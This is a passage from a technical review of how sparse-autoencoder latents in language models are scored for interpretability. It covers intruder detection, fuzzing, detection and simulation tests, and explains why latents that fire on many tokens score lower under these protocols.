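Finally, each latent's score is based on only 14 answers. If each answer has an 80% chance of being correct, and the answers are independent, the score has a standard error of about 0.11. This hardly affects the average over 1,000 latents, which SAEBench is designed to measure, but it matters to anyone who looks up one latent or a few dozen dense ones. Even with averaging, automated interpretability scores have often been poor at distinguishing SAE architectures, as Karvonen and colleagues note.

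### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, score latents without generating explanations, so a badly written explanation can't lower the score. A judge, either a person or a language model, receives five windows of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, and the judge has to pick out the fifth, the intruder, which doesn't.

In each trial, the four activating windows come from one randomly chosen tenth of the activation range, and the intruder comes from a pool of windows that activate other latents. The active tokens are marked in the four windows. In the intruder, random tokens are marked, about as many as the other windows have on average, so that the judge can't identify the intruder by the number of marks. A latent's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the ten tenths of the range, and guessing gives 20%.

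For the buffer latent, one trial might have four windows with "buffer" marked and a fifth with "yesterday" marked. Another might have windows on Buffy and film buffs. The judge could solve both trials without finding one sentence that covers them. Paulo and Belrose intend this, since they count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which text activates it, even if no short description captures the pattern.

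They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and did the intruder task themselves on 56 latents. Their average accuracy was 65%, rising to 78% on the strongest activations. If a person who doesn't recognise the intruder guesses at random among the five windows, 65% accuracy corresponds to recognising it on 56% of trials. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

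Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores for the same latents. The model usually scored lower than people, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for a person to see. The choice of judge still matters a lot, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27%, barely above guessing, on latents that people found fairly easy. The human scores are limited because they came from the researchers who designed the test, who saw only 10 to 20 trials for most latents.

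Because all four windows come from one tenth of the activation range, a latent can score well even if it means one thing when it fires strongly and another when it fires weakly. Paulo and Belrose tested for this with a variant in which all five windows activate the latent but one comes from a different tenth. Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one out 51% of the time when four windows came from the top tenth and one from the bottom, but only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing, with four weak windows and one strong one. This suggests that for many latents, strong and weak activations come from recognisably different text, though the asymmetry is hard to explain if activation strength simply tracks how much of one thing is present.

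They also tried replacing the judge with a small embedding model, which measured whether windows that activate the latent resemble each other more than they resemble other windows. Its results were close to chance except for the strongest activations, and they agreed less with people than the language-model judge's did (a correlation of 0.48, against 0.84).

### What counts as a good score

A detection score of 0.55 means little without knowing what a bad explanation would get. Paulo and colleagues report medians for several reference cases, mostly on Gemma 2 9B:

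| What the scorer was tested on | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 | |
| Model's own neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 | |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 | |
| SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| The same SAE, explanations written by a person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

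The useful range of fuzzing and detection scores is short, starting just above 0.5. A typical latent in a good SAE scores only about halfway between there and a perfect score. In the larger SAE, the middle half of latents score from 0.67 to 0.86 on fuzzing and from 0.63 to 0.85 on detection. A latent that scores 0.60 on either test is therefore poor, though still above the median for random weights. On simulation, 0.60 would be about twice the median.

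Sampling error makes low scores hard to interpret for a single latent. If a latent's true score is 0.55, a score measured from 200 independent answers has a standard error of about 0.035 and could easily come out at 0.50 or 0.60. That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish the latent from one with a random explanation. The median over hundreds of latents is much more precise.

For typical latents, showing the explainer 40 example windows instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score only from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 windows brought no further gain. Changing the window length made no significant difference. Explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B, while those by the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored lower, at 0.70.

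These are medians, however, and an individual latent's scores can depend heavily on which examples the explainer read. One latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers. When the explainer read windows from the whole activation range, it missed the food and wrote a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words of possession. That explanation scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, about what a latent with random weights would get. The explainer identified the food when it read only the strongest activations, and both scores were 0.89. The buffer latent, by contrast, did better with the whole range.

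### How far the tests agree

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations with each test and computed rank correlations between the scores. Fuzzing agrees well with simulation (0.75) and detection (0.73), but detection and simulation agree only moderately (0.44). Embedding and surprisal scores correlate well with detection (0.71 and 0.62) but only weakly with simulation (0.28 and 0.15).

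The pattern makes sense because simulation and fuzzing mostly measure whether an explanation identifies the right tokens, while detection, embedding and surprisal measure whether it identifies the right kind of passage. Simulation is also hard, so part of the gap may come from the scorer's limits. On a smaller set of 100 latents, the correlation between simulation and detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama as the simulator.

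One latent in Gemma 2 9B fires on phrases such as "is needed" in "This is needed because". Its explanation mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.90 in fuzzing, where the scorer could see that the marked words were verbs of this kind. It scored 0.43 in detection, below chance, because such verbs appear in all kinds of passages and the explanation doesn't identify which ones activate the latent. Anyone who saw only the detection score would probably dismiss the latent.

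Fuzzing and simulation can also score the same explanation very differently. The explanation of a latent for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily tell a marked web address from other marked text, but has more difficulty predicting which parts of the address the latent fires on.

To see which score comes closest to human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted 700 windows, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a correct description of the active tokens. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32) were much lower. This comparison is looser than the one for intruder detection, where people and models did the same task, because the raters here judged how well an explanation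 fitted a window rather than predicting where the latent fires.

Human ratings can have the same sampling problem. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025; CVPR 2026) that crowdsourced studies typically test only the inputs that activate a unit most. Such a study measures recall and misses weaker activations and inputs that match the explanation without activating the unit. Their own evaluation uses the correlation between activations and the explained concept, which simulation was designed to estimate.

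## How scores change with firing frequency

Researchers described dense latents as hard to interpret well before anyone plotted scores against density. Those early reports were based mostly on people reading examples. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most direct measurement of how scores change with density.

### Early reports

In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly of Anthropic compared TopK and Gated SAEs with the older kind, whose penalty depends on the sum of the activations. The newer SAEs gave better reconstructions, but the TopK ones had more latents that fired often. A TopK SAE with $k=50$ had 261 latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens, and one with $k=20$ had 54. A Gated SAE had 8 and an older-style SAE had 13, both with an L0 just under 40.

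Cunningham and Conerly then found that, in a run with $k=100$, dozens of latents fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. Some runs with larger $k$ had several latents that fired on 20% to 50% of tokens and had no clear explanation. The densest latents of an SAE with $k=20$ and 256,000 latents looked fine to them, so they concluded that dense latents are a problem only when L0 is high, and recommended sparser SAEs. But a small $k$ also limits how many latents can fire very often, so the densest latents in that SAE may have looked better because they were less dense.

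In an automatic explain-and-predict test of 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs, the newer SAEs scored about as well as the older kind. This result provides almost no evidence about dense latents. If 54 out of 256,000 latents fire on more than 1% of tokens, a random sample of 250 contains 0.05 of them on average.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper on JumpReLU SAEs has the same problem. They cite Anthropic's finding that frequent latents tend to be less interpretable at high L0, but they don't break down their own scores by frequency. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs, and Gemini Flash explained and simulated 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Fewer than 0.06% of latents in their residual-stream SAEs had a density above 10%, so the human raters probably saw no dense latents, and each batch of 1,000 contained fewer than one on average. Their finding that JumpReLU, TopK and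 Gated latents are about equally interpretable therefore describes sparse latents.

Random sampling works better when an SAE has many dense latents. Gao and colleagues scored 400 random latents from each of their GPT-2 small SAEs and could use the scores to "somewhat detect" the dense solutions that appear at $k=512$. But they found the trends hard to read, and by their own description the evidence that these latents are less interpretable is anecdotal.

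*Llama Scope* (October 2024), which describes a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, treats latents that fire too often as likely to be uninterpretable. As a check on training, it sets a target of keeping latents with density above 10% to less than 2% of the dictionary. The smaller SAEs in the set meet this target however training turns out, because they are TopK SAEs with $k=50$ and 32,768 latents. Their densities add up to at most 50, so fewer than 500 latents can exceed 10%, and 2% of the dictionary is 655.

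### The Google DeepMind measurement

Smith and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the version of the model tuned to follow instructions. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents, and they trained each type at several sparsity levels on instruction-tuning data.

Their explainer received a latent's strongest examples, further examples from each quantile of its activation range, and some random text in which the latent did not fire. The scorer then received unlabeled activating and non-activating sequences and estimated the highest token activation in each on a coarse scale. The score is the Spearman correlation between these estimates and the true values, so it depends only on how well the scorer ranks the sequences.

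This test falls between simulation and detection. Like detection, it requires one answer per sequence, but an explanation that separates active from inactive sequences without describing activation strength gets only partial credit.

Smith and colleagues found that average scores fell as firing frequency rose at every sparsity level, both for standard JumpReLU SAEs and for a variant with an extra penalty on frequent latents. At each sparsity level, the variant still had some latents that were both frequent and interpretable, so high frequency doesn't rule out a good score.

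Smith and colleagues grouped latents by frequency quantile, which limits what can be inferred from the trend about the densest ones. In an SAE with an L0 of 100, fewer than 1,000 latents can fire on more than 10% of tokens, but the top tenth of the dictionary contains about 13,000. If the quantiles were tenths, most latents in even the highest group would fire on less than 10% of tokens. Narrower groups at the top would isolate the dense latents better. The researchers describe the trend as negative but give no coefficient, and they measured it in one layer of one model.

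### Two ways to average the scores

Smith and colleagues also argue that the usual way of averaging scores hides the problem. If $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$ and $p_i$ its density, the uniform and frequency-weighted averages are

$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i s_i$$

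The uniform average is the expected score of a latent chosen at random from the dictionary, while the weighted average is the expected score of the latent behind a randomly chosen firing. The weighted average is closer to the scores a researcher sees when running a prompt through the model and looking up the latents that fire.

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60. Dense latents score 0.1 and all others score 0.7:

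| Dense latents | Share of all firings | Uniform average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 20 latents at 30% density | 10% | 0.699 | 0.64 |
| 100 latents at 40% density | 67% | 0.696 | 0.30 |

In the last row, fewer than 1% of the latents produce two thirds of the firings. The uniform average hardly changes, but the weighted average drops by more than half. A hundred dense latents is plausible, since Sun and colleagues' figures imply about that many in one of the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, though not necessarily at such high densities.

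Smith and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, in which an SAE reconstructs an $N$-dimensional activation entirely with $N$ uninterpretable latents and uses the rest of its dictionary to label particular pairs of adjacent words. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so in a dictionary of 131,072 latents the uninterpretable ones would make up only 2.7%. The uniform average could be close to perfect even though the interpretable latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

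Real dictionaries lie between these extremes, but their firings are quite concentrated in the densest latents. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of three TopK SAEs by density. Through the middle of the ranking, density fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20. With an exponent of −1, the 900 latents ranked 101 to 1,000 produce about as many firings as the 9,000 ranked 1,001 to 10,000.

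Smith and colleagues' results looked different depending on how they averaged the scores. Uniform averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher than JumpReLU SAEs at a given sparsity. When the averages were weighted by firing frequency, nearly all the SAEs scored lower as L0 rose. Smith and colleagues recommend plotting both averages.

Frequency weighting also makes any flaw in the test more important. Suppose the 100 dense latents in the last row of the table should score 0.5, but the test gives them 0.1 because it handles frequent latents badly. The weighted average should then be 0.57 instead of 0.30. The same error changes the uniform average by less than 0.003.

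Weighting latents by frequency does not suit every purpose. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies an SAE to a search model that turns each passage into a single vector. There too, frequent latents tended to be abstract and less interpretable, and the method reduces their influence by multiplying each activation by the latent's inverse document frequency. Under the usual definition, a latent active in every passage gets a weight of zero. Such a latent does not help tell passages apart, even if it accounts for much of each vector. Human annotators who read the descriptions of one passage's latents picked that passage out of ten with 94.3% accuracy.

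### Penalising frequent latents

Because the ordinary L0 penalty ignores how widely the densities are spread, Smith and colleagues added a term in the square of the density. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already suggested changing the loss to deal with frequent latents directly. In the notation used here, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the density at which the second term becomes as large as the first. They chose values of $p_0$ with the aim of suppressing latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens.

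With $p_0=0.1$, the penalty for a latent at 30% density is $1.2\lambda$, four times the ordinary penalty of $0.3\lambda$. For a latent at 0.37%, the average in the example above, the penalty is only 4% higher than before. Each additional firing adds $\lambda(1+2p_i/p_0)$ to the penalty, or $7\lambda$ for the latent at 30%, so that latent's weakest firings now have to reduce the reconstruction error seven times as much as before to be worthwhile.

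Smith and colleagues considered a simpler penalty on the squared density alone. For a given mean density, minimising this penalty is equivalent to minimising the variance of the densities. It penalises rare latents very little, and the resulting SAEs had neither very frequent nor very rare latents. Keeping the linear term left the lower part of the distribution mostly unchanged.

The new penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU SAEs, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Frequency-weighted interpretability scores tended to be better than those of standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0. At high L0, the new SAEs became more interpretable as L0 rose, while the other SAEs showed the opposite trend. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference.

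They were unsure whether the new SAEs were an improvement. They had not tried the SAEs on practical tasks such as steering the model, and they suspected that the penalty might only divide each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Training might do this because splitting a latent lowers the penalty whether or not the new latents are meaningful. Replacing a latent at 30% density with three latents at 10% that never fire together leaves L0 unchanged but halves the penalty, from $1.2\lambda$ to $0.6\lambda$. With thirty latents at 1%, the penalty falls to $0.33\lambda$.

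The improvement in the weighted score implies that the remaining latents score better. If the pieces scored the same as the original latent, the weighted average would not change, because their densities add up to the original density. But the improvement doesn't show whether the remaining latents are easier to understand or the test simply gives higher scores to rarer latents.

The reader who suggested that frequent latents might be basis directions of a dense subspace also asked why the spread of the densities should matter. The reader argued that ordinary sparsity losses are at least connected to the description length of the activations, whereas the squared term seemed ad hoc. Smith and colleagues replied that an ad hoc training method is acceptable if the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader accepted that, but doubted that automatic interpretability scores do so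 reliably. If that doubt is justified, researchers can't conclude from a better score that the penalty removed the right latents.

### Nested SAEs

Peter and Søgaard studied Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries. The first 16,384 latents must give a good reconstruction by themselves, as must the first 32,768 and all 65,536. They trained these SAEs and ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. They used Llama 3.1 70B for the interpretability tests.

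On simulation, the innermost latents had a mean correlation of 0.74 and the outermost 0.57. Nesting concentrates activation in the first latents, but the innermost group is still sparse on average, so its higher score doesn't show that dense latents are easier to explain. Even with $k=512$, the largest value Peter and Søgaard trained, the group's 16,384 latents can't have a mean density above 3.1%. They suggest that the training loss encourages the SAE to put its most meaningful latents first, which could raise the inner group's average without making its few dense latents easier to explain.

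They also plotted fuzzing scores for 400 randomly selected latents, measured as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correctly marked and incorrectly marked examples. In the Matryoshka SAEs, the first latents seemed to score above average, and scores then dropped quickly. The latents are grouped by quantiles of frequency according to the text, but by quantiles of latent index (position in the dictionary) according to the caption. If the caption is right, the plot mainly repeats the difference between inner and outer latents. If they are instead grouped by frequency, the plot's meaning depends on whether the order starts with the most or the least frequent latents. The plot is therefore weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

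### A test without written explanations

All of the automatic scores so far depend on a written explanation, so frequent latents could score badly because their explanations are poor. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used intruder detection, Paulo and Belrose's test in which a judge picks the odd one out of five examples. They applied it to Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure and in which each position is an amino acid (a residue) instead of a token.

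They first compared two groups of latents matched on activation frequency. Latents in one group recurred closely when the SAE was retrained from other random seeds, and those in the other did not. They found no difference in interpretability and attributed this to the matching, which had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where "almost no latent is crisply interpretable". They mention the band only to explain the null result, and don't report scores for its latents or the densities it covers.

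The rest of the paper allows a rough estimate of the high-frequency band's density. The SAE activates 256 of its 2,048 latents on each residue, so the average latent is active on 12.5% of residues, above the 10% that usually counts as dense in language models. For their main experiment, Jedryszek and Crook moved to a lower band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. One latent in that band fires strongly on 86.5% of prolines. Prolines make up about 5.5% of the residues in their data, so this latent fires strongly on about 4.8% of all residues. If the high-frequency band lies above the 60th percentile, its latents are active on at least that share of residues, and many are probably active on much more. The main experiment's screen discards only latents above 85% density. The high-frequency band therefore probably contains many dense latents, but some may fall below 10%.

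Most latents did poorly even in the lower-frequency band. Of the 141 that Jedryszek and Crook tested there, 17 (12%) reached an accuracy of 50%, where guessing gives 20%. Almost no latents in the high-frequency band reached that accuracy.

If bad explanations were the only reason for low scores, frequent latents should score about as well as others when no explanations are used. In this band they did not, which is evidence against that view. However, the judge still had to work out what the examples had in common, and it could only detect patterns that appeared in them.

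Each example was a window of 33 residues around a peak in the latent's activation, with the strongly active residues marked. If a latent tracks something that changes slowly along a whole protein, four such windows may not reveal it. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also seems to have relied mainly on which amino acids were marked. A simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids was right in 36.3% of trials, slightly more than the judge's 34.3%. In 150 trials where the most common marked amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other windows, the judge did no better than guessing. A latent that fires often and tracks context instead of a particular amino acid would probably fail this test even if it had a clear meaning.

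The intruder was not always a true negative. Jedryszek and Crook took it from a protein that supplied none of the latent's example windows, but did not check that the latent was inactive throughout the intruder window. The latent fired somewhere in the intruder in 5.8% of trials. This contamination was concentrated in the densest latents (its rank correlation with density was 0.79). Removing the contaminated trials changed overall accuracy only from 34.3% to 34.0%. But those trials came from the lower band, where one latent had contaminated intruders in 22 of its 24 trials. Such cases should be more common among latents that fire more often.

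The judge's settings mattered even more. In an early version, Jedryszek and Crook limited the judge's answers to 16 tokens, and it scored 17% on 20 latents that each respond to a known amino acid. When they raised the limit to 512 tokens, it scored 97% on the same latents. They do not say whether they made the comparison in the high-frequency band before or after this correction. If they made it before, many of the latents in that band could have failed because of the 16-token limit.

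## Why the scoring protocols penalise latents that fire often

Researchers designed the usual tests for latents that fire on very few tokens. When a latent fires on a tenth or a third of all tokens, routine choices such as the length of a window or the source of negative examples affect its score differently, and most of these choices lower it. The calculations below use simple models, not published measurements, to estimate how large these effects could be. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that a latent fires independently on each token.

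### Finding text where the latent is silent

Detection needs windows in which the latent never fires. If a latent has density $p$, a window of 32 tokens contains no firing with probability $(1-p)^{32}$. This probability is 97% for a density of 0.1% but only 3.4% for 10%.

Real latents often fire on several tokens in a row, which leaves more silent windows. To allow for this, suppose that the latent switches on and off at random and stays on for $\ell$ tokens on average. The probability of a silent window is then

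$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{(1-p)\,\ell}\right)^{31}$$

| Density | Silent windows, independent firings | Silent windows, runs of 5 tokens | Silent windows, runs of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 45% | 76% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 16% | 54% |
| 30% | 0.001% | 4.3% | 36% |

Paulo and colleagues collected activations on 10 million tokens, or about 312,000 windows, and their test needs 100 windows in which the latent never fires. If firings were independent across tokens, a latent that fires on 20% of tokens would have about 250 such windows in the whole collection, and one that fires on 30% would have three or four. Latents that stay on for long stretches don't have this shortage.

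The few silent windows are also unusual text. If a latent fires on common kinds of word, 32 tokens in a row without a firing are likely to be a table of figures, a piece of code or a list of names. The explanation "ordinary English prose" could therefore separate the two sets of windows quite well, even though it would be useless for understanding the latent. But an explanation that gives nearly the right words could do badly, because one matching token is enough to make the scorer predict a firing. If the explanation wrongly matches 2% of silent tokens, the scorer wrongly predicts a firing in 48% of silent windows, and the detection score can't exceed 0.76. At 5%, the limit is 0.60.

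Sparse latents rarely face this difficulty, because even a loose explanation seldom matches anything in an unrelated random window. Part of the score gap between sparse and dense latents may therefore exist because sparse latents score too high. Paulo and colleagues cite two 2024 works in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish a latent from others with similar directions.

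High scores can also arise without any learning in the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies of them with random weights. In many settings, the two groups of SAEs got similar automatic interpretability scores. (The random baseline of Paulo and colleagues instead randomised the SAE and left the language model unchanged.) A plausible reason is that a random transformer's activations still depend on the current word, so an SAE can learn latents for particular words, which are easy to explain. A good score for a sparse latent is therefore weaker evidence of a meaningful feature than it seems.

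Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder negatives from text that activates similar latents. This would narrow the gap between sparse and dense latents by lowering the sparse latents' scores, but dense latents would still have too few windows where they don't fire. Paulo and Belrose already take the intruder in their test from text that activates other latents, which should keep out some of the oddest passages. The latent under test must still not fire on the intruder, so dense latents face the same shortage there.

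A better fix for dense latents would be to compare tokens instead of windows. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens is inactive on the other 70%, most of which are in ordinary sentences, so a test could take tokens where the latent fires and tokens where it does not from the same passages.

### When most of the correct answers are yes

SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, has the opposite problem, because the latent can also fire in the randomly chosen windows. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring procedure in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* The test uses 14 windows of 21 tokens each, four from places where the latent fires and ten from random places in the text. A window counts as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its maximum activation anywhere in the window.

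At a density of 10%, a random window of 21 tokens contains a firing with probability $1-0.9^{21}$, or 89%. About 9 of the 10 random windows are then active, as are the other 4 windows, for a total of about 13 out of 14. The table shows what three crude strategies would score, ignoring firings below the 1% cut-off.

| Density | Active windows out of 14 | "No" to every window | "Yes" to the four chosen windows only | "Yes" to every window |
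|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.2 | 70% | 99% | 30% |
| 1% | 5.9 | 58% | 86% | 42% |
| 3% | 8.7 | 38% | 66% | 62% |
| 10% | 12.9 | 8% | 36% | 92% |
| 30% | 14.0 | 0% | 29% | 100% |

For a sparse latent, the second strategy is close to a perfect understanding of when the latent fires. For a dense latent, a judge would follow the same strategy if the explanation were narrow and fit only the strongest activations, and it would score far below a coin toss. If the explanation were vague enough to fit any text, the judge would answer "yes" every time and score 0.92 or more. The same dense latent could therefore score 0.36 or 0.92, depending mainly on how broad an explanation the explainer happened to write.

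The penalty on latents that fire often may also affect comparisons between whole SAEs. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each and L0 values from roughly 50 to 820. Interpretability scores were highest at low L0 and gradually declined as L0 rose. The average latent has a density of 0.3% at an L0 of 50 and 5% at an L0 of 820. At those densities, a judge that recognised only the four chosen windows would score 0.96 and 0.53 respectively, even if the latents were equally easy to understand. The real effect is probably smaller, since a few very dense latents pull up the mean and most latents fall below it.

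Wang and colleagues also compared these scores with how well the latents steer the model's output. The two rankings of SAEs agreed fairly well at an L0 of 50 (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.54) but not at all at 820 (−0.05). Base rates distorting the scores at high L0 would explain this drop, but so could steering becoming less dependable, and each comparison covers only 15 SAEs.

An even split between active and silent windows, which the detection test of Paulo and colleagues already uses, removes the distortion. Balanced accuracy also removes it, since answering "yes" to every window then scores 0.5. Neither method fully solves the problem for dense latents. An even split again requires silent windows, which are in short supply, and in a test with only one silent window, that window would determine half of the balanced accuracy.

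The downward trend that Smith and colleagues found may also depend on the share of silent text, because their score is a rank correlation between estimated and true peak activations. Consider an explanation that tells the scorer exactly which sequences are active but nothing about how strongly. If a share $s$ of the sequences is silent and the active ones all differ in strength, the rank correlation is

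$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{3s}{1+s+s^2}}$$

This value is 0.93 when the latent is inactive in half of the sequences, 0.52 when it is inactive in a tenth, and 0.17 when it is inactive in one in a hundred. An explanation of the same quality could therefore lose most of its score just because the latent is active in nearly every sequence.

Smith and colleagues don't specify the share of silent sequences, or what they did when a latent had too few. If silent sequences became rarer as density rose, the scoring method itself produces some of the downward trend. If they kept the share fixed for all latents, this effect disappears and the trend must have another cause. Reporting the share for each group of latents, or computing the correlation over active sequences only, would settle the question.

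### Patterns longer than the window

Latents that stay on for long stretches have plenty of silent windows, but a short window may hide the pattern they follow.

Suppose that a latent's value rises steadily over 256 tokens, the length of text that Paulo and colleagues gave the language model at a time. The variance of a steady rise is proportional to the square of its length, so a window of 32 tokens contains $(32/256)^2$, or 1.6%, of the variance. The remaining 98.4% lies in the differences between windows. A scorer that knows the correct rule, "rises as the text goes on", but can't tell where a window comes from can only predict the same small rise each time. Its correlation with the true values is at most

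$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{32}{256}\right)^2} = 0.125$$

A correct explanation would therefore get a simulation score of about 0.1. The limit is 0.25 with 64-token windows and 0.5 with 128-token windows. For a rise that spans 1,024 tokens, the limit with a 32-token window is 0.03.

Detection also works poorly if the latent fires only in the last third of the text, because active and silent windows look alike and the scorer can do little better than chance. The explainer has the same difficulty, because the windows it receives have nothing in common except that every token in them is active.

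These limits don't apply when the text gives a clue to its position, as it often does. A headline or a greeting suggests the beginning of a document, and a list of references suggests the end. Sentence-length patterns fit fairly well into 32 tokens, so the effect should be largest for latents that track patterns across a paragraph or a whole document.

Paulo and colleagues found that changing the window length made no significant difference to their scores, but this seems to be only weak evidence against this explanation because their sample probably contained very few dense latents. They compared medians and quartiles over about 500 latents from SAEs with about 131,000 latents. These SAEs have L0 values of at most 66, and since densities add up to L0, fewer than 660 latents, or 0.5% of the dictionary, can have a density above 10%. A random sample of 500 should therefore contain at most two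 or three dense latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a figure of 0.06% for similar SAEs, which implies fewer than one. Even if longer windows had raised the score of every dense latent from 0.5 to 0.9, the median would hardly have changed.

The experiment is good evidence that 32 tokens are enough for typical latents. To test whether this holds for dense latents, researchers would have to select latents by density and score each one at several window lengths.

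Paulo and colleagues used short windows partly because longer ones would require either fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive explainer. For scoring, at least, the added cost seems manageable. Detection on 100 windows of 32 tokens takes about 17,000 input tokens, most of them repeated instructions. With windows of 256 tokens, it would take about 39,000, still well below the 105,000 they estimate for simulation with short windows.

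Longer windows would make the shortage of negatives worse for latents that fire on scattered tokens. Even at a density of 1%, the latent would stay off throughout only 8% of 256-token windows, so no single window length suits all dense latents. A test could instead have the scorer predict whether the latent fires on one marked token in a long passage. The scorer would then have the context it needs, and negatives could come from passages where the latent fires on other tokens.

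### When every marked token must fit

Fuzzing normally marks every token on which the latent fires, and the scorer should accept a window only if all the marked tokens fit the explanation. A sparse latent might have one marked token in a window, while a latent at 30% density has about ten, all of which must fit.

If the scorer accepts each true token with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it accepts a window with ten marked tokens, all of them true, with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. It therefore wrongly rejects about 40% of such windows.

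The effect on the total score is smaller, because extra marks make wrong windows easier to reject. Suppose that the scorer mistakenly accepts 30% of the tokens on which the latent doesn't fire, and that negative windows have as many marks as positive ones:

| Marked tokens per window | Score if the scorer accepts 95% of true tokens | Score if it accepts 80% of true tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
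| 3 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

A few extra marked tokens can raise the score of a good explanation. But with ten marked tokens, the score of a fairly good explanation falls almost to the level of guessing, even though the scorer judges individual tokens as well as before.

A language model probably doesn't judge each token separately. After accepting nine marked nouns, it is likely to accept a doubtful tenth, which would make the penalty smaller. But the rule especially penalises a latent that fires throughout a passage, because the marked tokens then include "the", "of" and the commas. A scorer that follows its instructions literally would reject these under any explanation that names a topic.

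Marking one randomly chosen token per window would remove the effect, as would asking what share of the marked tokens fits the explanation. Simulation scoring already gives partial credit, since one wrong token out of ten lowers the correlation only a little.

### Which examples the explainer reads

The explanation itself may also be worse for a dense latent, because the strongest examples become less typical as density rises.

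SAEBench records activations on 2 million tokens. According to Wang and colleagues, the explainer reads ten of the latent's twelve strongest windows, plus five sampled in proportion to activation. A latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens fires about 200 times in this sample, so the twelve strongest windows represent roughly the top 6% of its firings. For a latent that fires on 30% of tokens, or 600,000 times, they represent the top 0.002%.

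Suppose activations along the second latent's direction are normally distributed. The latent then fires on every token more than 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. A typical firing is about 1 standard deviation above the mean, while the twelve strongest are more than 4.4 above it. These extreme values may come from rare words or formatting that have little to do with the latent's usual behaviour. An explainer that reads mostly these examples will probably describe the exceptions.

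The obvious fix is to sample examples from the latent's whole activation range, as several pipelines already do. Paulo and colleagues found that this raised average scores for typical latents but sometimes made the explanation too vague, as with the latent for leftover food.

The latent that fires on phrases such as "is needed" is a real example of one with a vague explanation, which scores 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In detection, the scorer wrongly accepted a window containing "down the road is better in the long run", where the latent doesn't fire despite the "is". Something in the surrounding text must determine whether the latent responds to the verb, and the explanation leaves it out.

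Paulo and colleagues don't give this latent's density, so it may not be dense. But the same failure should be common among dense latents. A latent that fires on 10% of tokens probably responds to common words, which also appear in most windows where it is silent. An explanation that names only the words will cause false alarms in detection, while fuzzing may not reveal the omission. A more precise explanation of this latent might well exist, in which case its score of 0.43 would reflect an incomplete explanation more than a meaningless latent.

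To write a more precise explanation, an explainer needs text on which the latent doesn't fire, but the main pipeline of Paulo and colleagues gives it only windows in which the latent fires. The prompt also requires a short description and forbids lists of possible interpretations, which doesn't favour a rule with several parts. If the latent fires on scattered tokens, each window still contains some unmarked tokens for comparison, but there are none if it fires on the whole window.

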